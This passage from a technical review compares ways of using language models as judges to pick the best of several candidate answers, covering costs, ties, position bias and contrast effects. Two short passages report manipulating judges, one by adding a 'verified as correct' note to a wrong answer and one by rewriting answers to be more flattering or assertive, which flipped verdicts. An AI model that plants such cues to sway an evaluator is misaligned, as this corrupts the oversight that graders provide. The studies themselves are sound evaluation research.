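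SEAL itself combines joint and pairwise judging. A joint call first sorts the eight answers into rough tiers, so that strong ones don't meet early. The answers then compete in a seven-match knockout tournament. Between rounds, another model makes the checklist more specific. For a task about checking whether three numbers are integers, an early item was whether a program handled details that the tests didn't cover. Later items were whether it checked all three inputs and rejected values such as 3.0. Refining the checklist added about four calls per task, but the full method picked the same top system as the reference on all four benchmarks, at a third of the cost of judging all pairs.

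### Small decision models

Using a cheaper judge may save more than making fewer calls. Since September 2026, several companies have released small "decision models", including Jev (discussed earlier). These models take a text and a question with fixed options and return a probability for each option in one forward pass, without generating text. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (Subramanian, 2026) tested 14 such models against four judge models that generate text.

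One test used joint judging, in which the judge saw all four answers to a request together. The table gives accuracy in percent and the cost of 1,000 judgments. Jev's price is an estimate based on the cost of a similar model at Jev's rates, with two calls per judgment to show the answers in different orders.

| Judge | Accuracy | Cost per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Jev 1.14 | 81.7 | About $0.17 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 76.2 | $0.29 |
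| GPT-5.6, no reasoning | 82.7 | $3.69 |
| GPT-5.6, with reasoning | 87.8 | $6.45 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, with reasoning | 88.5 | $14.76 |

The best decision model, DReX-Max, reached 87.0%, and the weakest, Kev-4B, reached 57.3%. Jev nearly matched GPT-5.6 without reasoning at about a twentieth of the cost. None of these judges wrote a checklist or an explanation.

Decision models can use checklists that another model writes. Claude Haiku wrote three to six questions per request, at $0.16 per 1,000 requests. The decision models then applied these and six general questions to each candidate answer separately. Extra questions cost little because the model reads the answer only once. The checklist raised Kev-4B's accuracy on the four-answer test to 71.0%. DReX-Max scored 84.7% with the checklist, slightly lower than without it, but the difference was not statistically significant.

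In another experiment, the number of calls was a poor guide to the price. For math and science problems with 16 candidate answers, GPT-5.6 solved each problem once, and Jev then checked whether each candidate agreed with that solution. These 17 calls cost $0.0051 per problem and found a correct answer 90.8% of the time. Having GPT-5.6 reason about and score each of the 16 candidates separately cost $0.0827 per problem and found a correct answer 91.2% of the time.

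The sixteenfold saving is relative to having an expensive judge score each answer independently. GPT-5.6 would also have reasoned only once if it had compared all the answers in one call, but Subramanian didn't test that option on the 16-answer problems. The method also needs problems with a single correct answer. On requests with precise instructions about form, where many different answers can be right, Kev-4B's accuracy was 28% with a reference solution and 50% with a checklist.

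Decision models are also weak on long texts, where even the strongest trailed GPT-5.6 by 10 to 12 points. Some were easy to manipulate. When Subramanian added a note to the wrong answer stating that it had been verified as correct, Jev reversed 23.3% of its correct verdicts and another model, Mercury-Decide, reversed 49.0%. DReX-Max reversed none, and GPT-5.6 without reasoning reversed 2.3%.

Their probabilities are useful for deciding when to pay for a better judge. On a test of following instructions, Subramanian let Jev judge every pair of answers and sent the 10% with the least certain verdicts to Claude Opus 5.5. This combination was 90.7% accurate and cost 15% as much as using Opus alone, which was 91.7% accurate. But on the four-answer test, no verdicts fell below the certainty threshold chosen in advance, so none went to Opus, and accuracy stayed at 82.0% when Opus alone would have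 reached 90.5%. Anyone using this approach would need a few hundred labelled examples from their own requests to set the threshold.

### Pools too large for one prompt

GPT-6 Astra accepts about a million tokens, which is enough for about 1,700 answers of 600 tokens each or 34 answers of 30,000 tokens each. If the pool is too large for one call, a program can split it into groups, have the judge pick a winner from each, and repeat with the winners until one remains. With N candidates and groups of g, this knockout takes (N − 1)/(g − 1) calls if the candidates divide evenly into groups in every round.

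The table compares the options for 64 candidates, again with 600 tokens for each answer and 600 for the instructions and request.

| Method | Calls | Rounds in sequence | Input tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 64 in one prompt | 1 | 1 | 39,000 |
| Knockout in groups of 16 | 5 | 2 | 43,800 |
| Knockout in groups of 4 | 21 | 3 | 63,000 |
| Independent scoring | 64 | 1 | 76,800 |
| Knockout in pairs | 63 | 6 | 113,400 |
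| All pairs | 2,016 | 1 | 3,628,800 |

Splitting 64 candidates into groups of 16 takes only 12% more input than putting them all in a single prompt. Four calls pick the group winners, and a fifth chooses among those. A knockout in pairs takes 63 comparisons and uses more input than independent scoring. It is also slow, because its six rounds must run one after another.

Each extra round also adds a chance of eliminating the best candidate. If that candidate has a 90% chance of winning each paired match, and the errors are independent, its chance of surviving six rounds is 0.9⁶, or about 53%. Two rounds of larger groups do equally well if the judge picks the best candidate from its group 73% of the time. The choice of group size therefore depends on how quickly the judge's accuracy falls as the list gets longer, as well as on the number of tokens.

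In *Knockout LLM Assessment*, Sandan, Dinh and Niehues (2025) tested knockout tournaments with three Llama models as judges of university exam answers and translations. The judge scored both answers in each match, the higher scorer advanced, and an answer's final score was the average over its matches. The average correlation with human scores was 0.405 for independent scoring and 0.441 for the knockout. Showing each pair in both orders doubled the computation and raised the correlation to 0.475. On translations, however, the largest model's correlation fell from 0.397 with independent scoring to 0.268 with the knockout, despite the extra computation. Sandan and colleagues suggest that a capable judge can rate a translation well without comparing it to another, and that a second translation only adds noise.

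Larger groups look much more efficient in a simulation from *Pairwise Comparison for Bias Identification and Quantification* (Haak and Schaer, 2025). The simulation ranked 1,000 texts, each with a hidden score, using comparisons that were sometimes wrong. Twenty-four rounds of paired comparisons took 12,000 calls and produced a ranking with a correlation of 0.92 with the hidden scores. Three rounds of ten-text lists reached 0.93 with 300 calls. Haak and Schaer counted each ten-text call as five paired calls because it contains five times as many texts. By that count, the lists took the equivalent of 1,500 paired calls, a saving of 87.5%.

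Each list of ten gives 45 pairwise comparisons, so the 300 lists gave 13,500. For the same number of comparisons, lists produced worse rankings than separate pairs, but they were still more cost-effective because each comparison cost much less. No language model read the lists in this simulation, so the result doesn't account for any accuracy a real judge might lose when comparing ten texts instead of two.

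## Why might judging answers together beat scoring them one at a time?

To pick the best of five answers, a judge only needs to rank them. Scoring them independently also requires the scores from five separate calls to be on the same scale. A judge that reads the answers together can compare them directly. The experiments give fairly good, though not uniform, evidence that comparison helps, but much weaker evidence that a judge chooses better when it sees all the answers at once instead of two at a time.

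### One scale across separate calls

Suppose candidate i has true quality qᵢ, and the judge's score for it is off by bᵢ. The difference between two scores is then

(qᵢ + bᵢ) − (qⱼ + bⱼ) = (qᵢ − qⱼ) + (bᵢ − bⱼ).

Suppose one drum note deserves an 8 and another a 7. A judge that scores them separately will pick the wrong one if it scores the first a point too low and the second a point too high. A judge that compares them in a single call may be too generous to both, but that shared error doesn't change which one it picks. Comparing them together doesn't remove errors that affect only one candidate, such as a preference for its length.

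Singh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *V1*, make this argument about models that check their own code and mathematics. They appeal to the Bradley–Terry model, a standard model of paired comparisons, which gives each candidate a strength s and sets

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(sᵢ − sⱼ))).

Adding 3 to every strength changes none of these probabilities, so comparisons alone can't fix an absolute scale.

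A judge that scores every answer two points too high still gives the best answer the highest score. Scoring answers one at a time can fail when the judge's errors differ from one answer to the next, or when the judge gives several answers the same score.

### Ties at the top

Judges often give different answers the same score. In one of Singh and colleagues' examples, a model scored 16 programs for the same task, of which 4 were correct. It gave 12 of them a perfect 10 and ended up with one that was too slow for large inputs. When the model compared the programs in pairs, it chose a faster one that was correct. In *CodeJudgeBench* (2025), a test of judges on code, several models produced ties about half the time when they scored answers separately on a scale of 1 to 5.

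Eddie Landesberg measured what such ties cost in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*. The data were 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots, with four answers each from Llama models. GPT-5 scored every answer separately from 0 to 100. A reference score that came with the data stood in for true quality. Landesberg then computed how much of the possible gain the judge captured:

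(quality of the judge's picks − quality of random picks) / (quality of the best answers − quality of random picks).

GPT-5 captured 21.0%. It found the best answer for 31.6% of prompts, compared with about 25% for a random pick among four.

GPT-5 gave both answers the same score in two thirds of all pairs, although only 16% of pairs had the same reference score. For 99% of prompts, at least two answers tied for the top score, so the final choice among them was random.

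Landesberg attributes this to coarse scoring, since GPT-5 used only about 20 different values, but that can't be the full explanation. If a judge spread its scores evenly and independently over 20 values, the top score among four answers would be tied only about 10% of the time. GPT-5 must have been giving similar answers the same few scores.

### Agreement between requests and within them

GPT-5's scores correlated at 0.47 with the reference scores, a level many developers would accept. An invented example shows that a judge can have a much higher correlation and still choose badly.

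| Answer | Reference score | Judge's score |
|---|---|---|
| Leap years, answer A | 9 | 8 |
| Leap years, answer B | 8 | 9 |
| Drum note, answer A | 3 | 2 |
| Drum note, answer B | 2 | 3 |

The judge picks the worse answer both times, but the correlation over all four rows is still 0.95 because it scores the good leap-year answers above the poor drum notes.

To separate the two kinds of agreement, Landesberg split each score into the average for its prompt and the answer's deviation from that average. Selection depends only on the deviations. The correlation between the judge's deviations and the reference deviations is −1 in the table and was 0.27 in the real data. Differences between prompts accounted for 81% of the variance in the reference scores and 74% of the variance in GPT-5's, so the overall correlation mostly reflected these differences, which don't help choose among answers to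 the same prompt.

Adjusting the scores afterwards doesn't help select better answers. Landesberg tried corrections that stretch or compress a judge's scale without changing the order of its scores. Across five judges, these corrections raised the overall correlation by about 23% on average but left the captured gain practically unchanged, as expected, since the order decides which answer wins.

Independent scoring works much better with a stronger judge. On a shared sample of 500 prompts, GPT-5.2's independent scores had a within-prompt correlation of 0.70 and captured 69.4% of the possible gain, while Llama-3.3-70B's had a correlation of 0.23 and captured 18.6%.

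### Direct comparison, with two answers and with four

Landesberg also had GPT-5 compare answers directly, on 7,000 pairs for which separate scores existed.

| | Separate scores | Direct comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Ties | 59.8% | 3.9% |
| Correct verdicts, leaving out ties | 75.2% | 81.1% |
| Captured gain | 21.1% | 61.2% |

Most of the improvement came from picking a winner where separate scores tied. With ties counted as half right, separate scoring was 60.5% accurate and direct comparison was 80.6% accurate. Separate scoring would have reached about 75% if it had been as accurate on the tied pairs as on the others. Where separate scores tied but the reference favoured one answer, direct comparison picked that answer 78.5% of the time.

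The captured gains are somewhat flattering, because 500 of the pairs contained a deliberately unhelpful answer that almost any judge would reject.

With four answers per prompt, the results conflict. Landesberg first combined whatever pairwise verdicts were available for 3,741 prompts, and the captured gain rose from 20.7% to 51.3%. But hardly any prompt had all six comparisons. In a stricter test, the judge compared every pair, and did worse than with separate scores:

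| Judge | Prompts | Separate scores | All six pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 100 | 26.2% | 12.3% |
| GPT-5 | 40 | 79.8% | 68.6% |

The comparisons also used more than twice as many tokens. These samples are small, and GPT-5's 79.8% is so far from its 21.0% on the main data that the two tests can hardly be alike. But the stricter test is closer to real selection than the matched pairs are, and it gave the opposite result. Landesberg concludes that the benefit of comparison depends on the judge and the task. None of these tests gave the judge all four answers in one call.

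### GenSelect: one model in both formats

*GenSelect* (Toshniwal, Sorokin and colleagues, 2025) provides the cleanest test of larger groups. QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model, wrote 64 solutions to each of 256 problems from American mathematics competitions, then judged them in two ways. In the independent format, it checked one solution at a time and ended with "Yes" or "No". In the joint format, it read summaries of 16 solutions at a time and chose the best from each group, then compared the four winners in a final call.

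| Way of choosing among 64 solutions | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Reward model with 72 billion parameters | 66.8% |
| Majority vote | 68.4% |
| QwQ, one solution at a time | 69.1% |
| QwQ, joint judging | 72.1% |
| QwQ, joint judging repeated eight times, then a vote | 73.4% |
| A perfect selector | 85.2% |

Joint judging gained 3.0 points over independent checking, or about eight problems out of 256. This gain is encouraging but could partly be luck. The two prompts also differed in more than format, since the joint one included instructions to group the solutions by final answer and explain the contradictions between them.

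Toshniwal and colleagues then varied the group size. Accuracy was 72.1% with groups of 2, 72.6% with 4, 72.3% with 8 and 72.1% with 16. As they point out, this favors large groups, which need far fewer calls in a knockout. But it also means that pairs alone produced the full gain, and seeing sixteen solutions at once did not improve the choice.

### Pairs of programs, one right and one wrong

*OpenDeepThink* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026) found a larger gap. The study drew 500 pairs of programs for olympiad problems, each with one program that passed the official tests and one that failed. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro picked the right program in 86% of pairs when it saw both programs together, and in 59% when it judged each one alone.

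The two figures measure slightly different things. The 59% counts only the pairs in which the model accepted the right program and rejected the wrong one. When it judged programs one at a time, it accepted 96.4% of the right ones but rejected only 62.2% of the wrong ones, so in many pairs it accepted both. A selector that broke ties at random would be right in half of them, which would raise the score for independent judging to about 79%. The advantage of comparison here is then closer to 7 points than 27.

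Zhou and colleagues also tested selection from pools of 20 programs, on 64 hard problems. A random program was right 11% of the time. Picking a program using 14 separate verdicts on each raised this to 26%. Comparing each program with only four others did about as well, at 23%, and used a seventh as many calls.

Zhou and colleagues' full system also rewrites the better programs after each round of comparisons, using the judge's criticisms. It solved 50% of the hard problems. A rival system that improved each program independently and then judged them separately solved 41% with a similar number of calls. Zhou and colleagues attribute the 9-point difference to selection, because the two final pools were similar in average quality (36% of programs correct against 33%). That explanation is reasonable, though the two systems were selecting from different pools.

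Comparison also needs a judge that can tell better answers from worse ones. On 82 exam questions from many fields, the accuracy of the system's choices fell from 58.5% to 54.3% over two rounds of rewriting. The losses were mainly in the humanities and social sciences and a mixed "other" category. Together these had only 18 questions, too few to establish much, but those questions are closer than olympiad programs to the requests CHOPS is meant for.

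### Is it comparison, or seeing everything?

Few experiments separate these two explanations. In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, Victor Wang, Michael Zhang and Eunsol Choi ran GPT-4o in all three formats on MT-Bench, a set of chatbot conversations, and counted how often it agreed with human raters when the raters were unanimous. In the joint format, GPT-4o ranked six answers at once.

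The table sets their results beside the others. All figures are percentages correct, and they are comparable only within a row.

| Source | Task and judge | One at a time | Pairs | Larger groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singh and colleagues | Programming contests, GPT-OSS-20B | 66.1 | 73.3 | – |
| Singh and colleagues | Real software bugs, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 28.3 | 33.3 | – |
| Toshniwal and colleagues | Competition mathematics, QwQ-32B | 69.1 | 72.1 | 72.1 |
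| Wang, Zhang and Choi | Chatbot answers, GPT-4o | 80.5 | 85.6 | 86.8 |

Singh and colleagues had the judge rate programs from 1 to 10 both in pairs and one at a time, so the scale can't explain the gains from pairwise judging. They gave the pairwise judge more calls, but it also did better when the budgets were equal. With 64 calls in total, a small Qwen model averaged about 45% on coding tasks with pairwise judging and 33% with separate scoring.

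In the two rows that cover all three formats, most or all of the gain comes from judging two answers together instead of scoring one at a time. Judging many together adds at most another 1.2 points.

The results in earlier sections are mixed. Command A chose better answers with CHOPS than by comparing pairs, but CHOPS also had a checklist, which may explain part of the gain. In SEAL, a joint ranking of eight answers agreed less with the reference than independent scores did. Together, these results suggest that joint judging can provide the benefit of comparison in one call if the judge can handle the longer prompt.

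Small judges may do worse when they compare answers together. On RewardBench, Llama-3.1-8B reached 79.3% when it scored answers separately and at most 76.8% when it compared them in pairs. Wang, Zhang and Choi therefore recommend that large judges compare answers in pairs or lists and that small judges score them separately.

GPT-4o also ranked answers most accurately when it gave its list immediately. When it first wrote out its verdict on every pair, accuracy fell from 86.8% to 83.7% on MT-Bench and by more on both other benchmarks. The checklist and explanation in CHOPS differ from a long series of pairwise verdicts, but the result is a reason not to assume that more writing leads to a better choice.

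### Averaging scores to break ties

Defenders of independent scoring can reply that many ties are an accident of how programs read the score. A judge assigns a probability to every possible score, and the usual method keeps only the most likely one. The alternative is to take the average,

Σₖ k · P(k),

where P(k) is the probability of score k. Wang, Zhang and Choi illustrate this with two answers that both get a 5 as their most likely score. Their averages are 3.84 and 3.31, so the first answer wins.

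When judges scored answers separately on RewardBench, averaging raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 84.0% to 88.0% and Llama-3.1-8B's from 72.2% to 79.3%. GPT-4o reached 90.5% when it compared pairs, also with averaging. On MT-Bench, averaging raised the accuracy of separate scoring from 80.5% to 83.2%, while comparing pairs and comparing lists both reached 85.9%. For a strong judge, averaging therefore closes about half or more of the gap between separate scoring and comparison, without extra calls.

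Averaging the possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge gives each one, works best when the judge doesn't write its reasons first. Once it has written them, it tends to put nearly all its probability on one score, so the average adds little. The method also needs access to token probabilities.

Without that access, a program can ask for the score several times and average the replies. When Landesberg did this five times per answer on 500 prompts, the share of prompts with a tie for the top score fell from 99% to 29%, but the accuracy of the choice rose only from 48.4% to 51.4%. Repeating the scoring only for the two leading answers, and only when their scores were close, gave nearly the same result with 7.7 calls per prompt instead of 20.

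Breaking ties produced only a small improvement. If ties merely hid a preference the judge already had, breaking them should have helped more. Comparing answers directly probably helps the judge detect differences that it misses when it reads one answer alone.

*TrustJudge* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) found that separate scores and direct comparisons still disagree after averaging. With Llama-3.1-70B as the judge, the two formats conflicted in 23.3% of pairs. A finer scale and averaging reduced this to 14.9%. These figures include pairs that tie in one format but not the other, so not every conflict is a reversed verdict.

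### Cycles in pairwise verdicts

Comparing answers in pairs also provides contrast, and each prompt stays short, but the verdicts may be inconsistent. Suppose candidates 1, 2 and 5 all beat the other two drum notes, but 1 beats 2, 2 beats 5, and 5 beats 1. Each of the three then has three wins, so the program again has to choose among them at random.

In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) measured how often this kind of inconsistency happens. They took answers from three models at a time and had the judge compare each pair in both orders. GPT-4-Turbo's verdicts were inconsistent for 4.0% of instructions when the three models differed clearly in quality and for 8.5% when they were close. In selection, the candidates are usually close because they often all come from one model.

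GPT-3.5-Turbo's verdicts were inconsistent for 21% to 23% of instructions. A judge that chose at random between each pair would produce a cycle (A beats B, B beats C, C beats A) 25% of the time, so GPT-3.5-Turbo was barely more consistent than chance on these answers.

Xu and colleagues recommend comparing every pair and fitting Bradley–Terry strengths to the results. This always produces scores, and it works well for ranking models over hundreds of instructions, where occasional cycles average out, but there is much less to average for a single request. In the example where candidates 1, 2 and 5 have three wins each, their fitted strengths would be equal if every verdict counted the same. Using the judge's probabilities instead of plain wins could separate them.

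Wang and colleagues found that most inconsistencies come from ties rather than true cycles, as when a judge rates A equal to B and B equal to C but prefers A to C. To replace a tie, their program adds up the judge's probabilities for each outcome over both orders of the answers and takes the largest sum. This cut the share of inconsistent groups from 15.2% to 4.4%. Cycles are a real drawback of judging in pairs, but they are fairly rare with a capable judge and careful use of its probabilities.

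### What only a joint view allows

A judge that sees all the candidates at once can apply the same criteria to each. In separate comparisons, it might prefer note 1 to note 2 for its clear request, and note 2 to note 5 for its tone. Changing criteria like this can cause cycles. The single checklist in CHOPS should make such changes less likely, although no experiment has tested this directly.

The judge can also notice contradictions between answers. If four solutions give 12 and one gives 15, it can look for the step where they diverge and check it. A judge that sees only the solution that gives 15 has no hint about which step to check. Comparing solutions in pairs also reveals contradictions when the two disagree, and a knockout tournament eventually compares the surviving answers with each other. This may be why groups of two did as well as groups of sixteen in GenSelect.

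Merging answers makes the fullest use of seeing them together. An early system, *LLM-Blender* (2023), ranked candidates by comparing pairs, then used a specially trained model to combine the top few, for example three. When Khairi and colleagues moved from choosing one answer to merging several, they used neither the ranking nor the special training. They argue that the merging model should receive every candidate at once so that it can compare them all and take the best parts of each.

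Khairi and colleagues had Command A translate each text five times and then merge its own translations. In German, Russian and Chinese, the merged versions scored higher on average than the best single candidate, which the researchers identified using reference translations. Even a perfect selector would therefore have done worse than merging. The same model wrote and merged the translations, so a stronger translator can't explain the result, though the chance to revise may have contributed.

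Merging depends more on model size than rating does. Khairi and colleagues tried models from 4 to 111 billion parameters in both roles and found the small ones more useful as independent raters and the large ones more useful for merging. Results on school mathematics were mixed. Combining a correct calculation with an incorrect one usually gives an incorrect result, whereas a letter can take its opening from one draft and its request from another.

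Repeated merging can also lose correct answers. Singh and colleagues examined a method that repeatedly merges groups of solutions, and counted the problems for which at least one correct program remained in the pool. The number fell every round, because merging sometimes discarded or spoiled correct programs that were in the minority. Selection leaves every candidate unchanged. On one coding benchmark, selection with 48 pairwise comparisons reached 76% accuracy, higher than repeated merging reached at any point.

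Comparing answers can also be combined with merging them. Singh and colleagues had the model merge solutions for two rounds, used comparisons to keep the better half of the pool, and then resumed merging. On a competition with 30 problems, this reached 93.3% accuracy, and it got to a given accuracy sooner than merging alone.

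## What goes wrong when all candidates share one context?

When a judge compares all candidates in one call, its verdict on an answer can depend on things outside that answer, such as its position in the list, the quality of the other answers, and a checklist that covers the whole pool. Scoring each candidate in its own call removes most of these influences. The harm they do depends on the judge and on how close the candidates are in quality, and some remedies use more compute than the single call saves.

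### Position bias

*Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) cites earlier findings that language models make the best use of information at the beginning and end of a prompt. The third answer in a list of five might therefore be at a disadvantage. Tests with two answers can't detect this because neither answer is in the middle.

Most measurements nevertheless come from pairs. In the same paper, four judges each compared 1,200 pairs of summaries in both orders and had to pick a winner every time. GPT-OSS-120B chose the same position in both orders for 24% of pairs, so swapping the summaries swapped the winner. DeepSeek-V3.1 did this for 53% of pairs, while a judge that picked at random would do it for 50%. CHOPS also forces a choice, since the judge must name one index.

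According to a survey, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), position bias is strongest when the answers are close in quality. Five samples from one model are often that close. A wrong choice between two nearly equal answers does little harm. If the judge prefers candidate 2 to candidate 5 among the drum notes because it comes earlier, the user still gets an equally useful note. The bias is more harmful when answers look alike but differ on one important point, such as candidates 1 and 2, only one of which asks the neighbour for anything.

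Measuring position bias properly also requires separating it from randomness. *Judging the Judges* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2024), which studied both pairs and lists, therefore uses three measures: whether a judge repeats its verdict on an identical prompt, whether the verdict stays the same when the answers are reordered, and how strongly the judge favours particular positions.

Results for longer lists are mixed. Shuffling the candidates made little difference to Universal Self-Consistency or to the ranking of 15 antennas. But *Position Bias Undermines Preference Consistency in Listwise LLM-Based Reranking* (2026) reports that position bias made models' preferences less consistent. It tested lists of 15, 25 and 50 recommended items, each in 20 different orders. Its three models had only three to seven billion parameters, so a large judge with five candidates may do much better.

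The output format also affects position bias. In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, judges showed the most position bias when they ranked a list directly and the least when they first compared candidates in pairs. But GPT-4o was more accurate when it ranked directly, so less position bias doesn't guarantee a better choice.

### What shuffling and repeating can fix

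The usual remedy is to run the judge several times with the candidates in different orders and combine the results. If the judge picks one winner in each pass, the program can take a vote. If the judge ranks all the candidates, the program can use a Borda count, which gives each candidate a point for every rival ranked below it. Five candidates have 120 possible orders, but five rotations of the list are enough to put each candidate in each position once.

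A simple model shows how much voting over rotated orders helps. Suppose a judge picks the first candidate with probability b and otherwise picks the best one. With b = 0.3, it finds the best of five candidates 76% of the time from one random order, and more than 99% of the time by voting over five rotations, if its errors are independent. With b = 0.9, the five rotations raise its success rate only from 28% to about 48%. If the judge always picks the first candidate, each candidate gets one vote and the result is a tie.

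Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *OSCAR*, derived a similar limit for pairs. Let D be the share of verdicts for the first position minus the share for the second when two answers are equally good. Averaging over both orders removes the unfair advantage, but it doesn't restore the judge's sensitivity to quality. Near equal quality, the averaged verdicts are only

1 − D²

times as sensitive as those of the same judge without the bias. A judge that picks the first of two equal answers 90% of the time has D = 0.8 and keeps 36% of its sensitivity. If its errors are independent, it needs about 2.8 times as many judgments to tell two close answers apart equally reliably.

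The formula's predicted losses had a correlation of 0.99 with the observed losses across 15 judges, measured on a logarithmic scale. Liu and colleagues also found that DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B chose the first answer in more than 99% of the judgments where it saw the same pair in both orders. Averaging can't recover this judge's preference between two answers, because its choices almost never depended on the answers themselves.

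### When repetition costs more than separate calls

Repeated passes quickly use up the saving from a single call. With P tokens of instructions and request, N candidates and y tokens per answer, R joint passes read R(P + Ny) tokens, while independent scoring reads N(P + y). The joint passes read more once

R > N(P + y) / (P + Ny).

With two or more candidates, the right-hand side is always less than 1 + P/y. So if the answers are at least as long as the shared part of the prompt, two joint passes read more than separate calls do, for any number of candidates. The table applies the formula to five candidates.

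| Shared prompt | Tokens per answer | Joint passes that still read less than five separate calls |
|---|---|---|
| 600 | 100 | 3 |
| 600 | 600 | 1 |
| 600 | 2,000 | 1 |
| 50,000 | 600 | 4 |

These limits shift a little with the length of the judge's output. At the GPT-6 Sol prices used earlier, with 600-token answers and 200 tokens of output per call, 1,000 requests cost $18.40 with two joint passes, $22 with separate calls and $27.60 with three joint passes. If the joint judge writes 600 tokens per pass, two passes cost $26.40, more than the separate calls.

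Caching saves more with separate calls than with joint passes, because shuffling the candidates changes everything after the request. Later joint passes can therefore reuse only the instructions, the request and any source document. In the last row of the table, if cached text costs a tenth of the ordinary price, three joint passes are slightly cheaper than separate calls, and four are more expensive.

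Judging all five rotations of five 600-token answers takes 18,000 input tokens, the same as comparing all ten pairs once. Using every rotation to reduce position bias therefore removes the main advantage of one-pass selection, its lower token use.

Shuffling the candidates once at random is still worth doing, since it needs no extra model calls. If a program always lists the greedy output first, a judge biased towards the first position will pick it too often, and sampling will seem to help less than it could. Shuffling turns this systematic error into a random one, although it doesn't make any individual verdict more reliable.

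Other remedies change the judge or correct for its bias. One method in the study of recommended items measures the bias in advance by placing a known good item in every position of up to 150 practice lists and repeating each placement five times. For lists of five with one good item each, this would take up to 3,750 calls, though only once per judge. *LLM-based Listwise Reranking under the Effect of Positional Bias* (2026) recommends fine-tuning instead, on the grounds that repeated runs require too much computation. It also cites studies in which training on shuffled lists made rankings less effective overall.

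*Self-Calibrated Listwise Reranking with Large Language Models* (2024) uses a more radical design for ranking search results, in which the model encodes each candidate separately so that the candidate's position doesn't affect its encoding. Reversing or shuffling the list didn't significantly reduce performance. A user who can only send prompts to a commercial judge can't change how it encodes candidates.

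### When a poor candidate changes the winner

Suppose a judge prefers answer A to answer B. Adding a poor answer C should not make it prefer B to A. Choice theory calls this requirement independence of irrelevant alternatives. For a judge whose verdicts are partly random, it means that

P(A | {A, B, C}) / P(B | {A, B, C}) = P(A | {A, B}) / P(B | {A, B}),

where P(A | {A, B, C}) is the probability that the judge picks A from a pool of all three.

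Independent scoring meets this requirement automatically, apart from randomness in the scores, because C doesn't affect the calls that score A and B. In a joint call, C can affect the choice. A contrast effect may make a curt note seem polite next to a threat to call the landlord. Anchoring may occur if the four-paragraph note comes first, sets the standard for length and makes the others look thin. A decoy, which resembles one candidate but is clearly worse, makes that candidate look better.

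In CHOPS, a poor new candidate can also change the result by changing the checklist. In the leap-year example, splitting the question about the comparison in two was enough to put candidate 2 ahead of candidate 1. Suppose a fourth answer, which no parent would want, compares leap years to interest on a mortgage. After reading it, the judge might write one question about whether an answer makes a comparison and another about whether a child would know the thing it compares leap years to. A judge that follows the count would then switch from candidate 1 to candidate 2, although neither answer has changed.

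Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, tested this kind of dependence in lists of three. They had two Llama 3 models rank answers A, B and C to a request, and then A, B and D. They listed A and B in the same order both times and counted how often the models reversed their ranking of the two.

| Judge | Changed answer comes last | Changed answer comes first |
|---|---|---|
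| Llama 3 8B | 10.5% | 17.0% |
| Llama 3 70B | 7.1% | 13.5% |

Reversals were more common when the changed answer came first. One plausible reason is that these models read from left to right, so an answer at the start of the list can affect how the model processes A and B, while an answer at the end can affect only what the model writes afterwards.

The figures don't measure how often the winner would change, since a reversal between second and third place doesn't affect the winner. They also combine the effects of contrast, anchoring and decoys with simple instability, because any change to a prompt can change a close verdict. Both judge models are also old. Still, the larger model was less affected. A dependence of around one case in ten is large enough to matter when CHOPS improves answers by a similar margin.

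Comparing answers in pairs keeps C out of the comparison between A and B, but it allows cycles again. On the same dataset, the two models gave intransitive verdicts in 10.8% and 7.6% of samples.

One benefit of reading the answers together is that even a poor candidate can contradict a better one and so show the judge which fact to check. It would therefore be wrong to require the judge to assess each answer completely independently.

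### Attractive flaws

Two experiments with pairs provide some support for the untested suspicion of Khairi and colleagues that an odd sample can mislead a joint judge.

*The Comparative Trap* (Jeong, Park and colleagues, 2024) compared separate scoring with pairwise judging on an ordinary set of answers from MT-Bench and an adversarial set, LLMBar. In LLMBar, the worse answer looks impressive but doesn't follow the instruction. The table gives the percentage of correct verdicts.

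| Judge | Adversarial, scored separately | Adversarial, compared in pairs | Ordinary, scored separately | Ordinary, compared in pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 52.4 | 36.1 | 51.6 | 60.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 78.1 | 68.0 | 61.7 | 67.2 |
| GPT-4 | 82.8 | 77.7 | 54.6 | 67.9 |
| GPT-4o | 87.8 | 85.9 | 52.3 | 69.4 |

Every judge did better with comparison on the ordinary answers but worse on the adversarial ones. Jeong and colleagues explain this with the example of an interviewer who prefers the more fluent of two candidates for an engineering job, although the other has better technical skills. Seeing the candidates together, the interviewer gives too much weight to the most obvious difference.

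Some of the contrast between the two sets comes from the scoring method. On the adversarial set, the separate scores were averages over the judge's token probabilities, which avoids most ties, while on the ordinary set the judge wrote a number. Averaging alone could account for the 1.9-point difference for GPT-4o on adversarial answers, but hardly for the 16-point difference for GPT-3.5-turbo.

All four judges in the table did slightly worse on adversarial pairs when they explained their reasoning first. Jeong and colleagues read the explanations for 100 wrong verdicts and found that in 64 of them, the judge had correctly described the weakness of the answer it then chose. This is a problem for CHOPS, because a checklist can help a judge notice a flaw but doesn't ensure that the judge gives it enough weight.

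One remedy, PREPAIR, has the judge analyse each answer in a separate call and then compare the answers with those analyses in view. On adversarial pairs, it raised GPT-4o-mini's accuracy from 68.0% to 78.1% and GPT-3.5-turbo's from 36.1% to 54.2%. When these judges wrote the same kind of analysis for both answers in one prompt, they reached only 68.7% and 37.6%. GPT-4o scored 86.2% whether it analysed the answers separately or together. So separate contexts help weaker judges a lot and perhaps don't help strong ones at all. With five candidates, PREPAIR would take six calls.

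Tripathi and colleagues tested attractive flaws more directly. They took pairs of MT-Bench answers and had a model rewrite the losing answer to be more assertive, more elaborate or more flattering, with instructions not to change the facts. They then asked the judges again. Averaged over four open judges, the preference flipped in about 35% of cases when the judges compared the two answers directly and 9% when they scored each answer separately.

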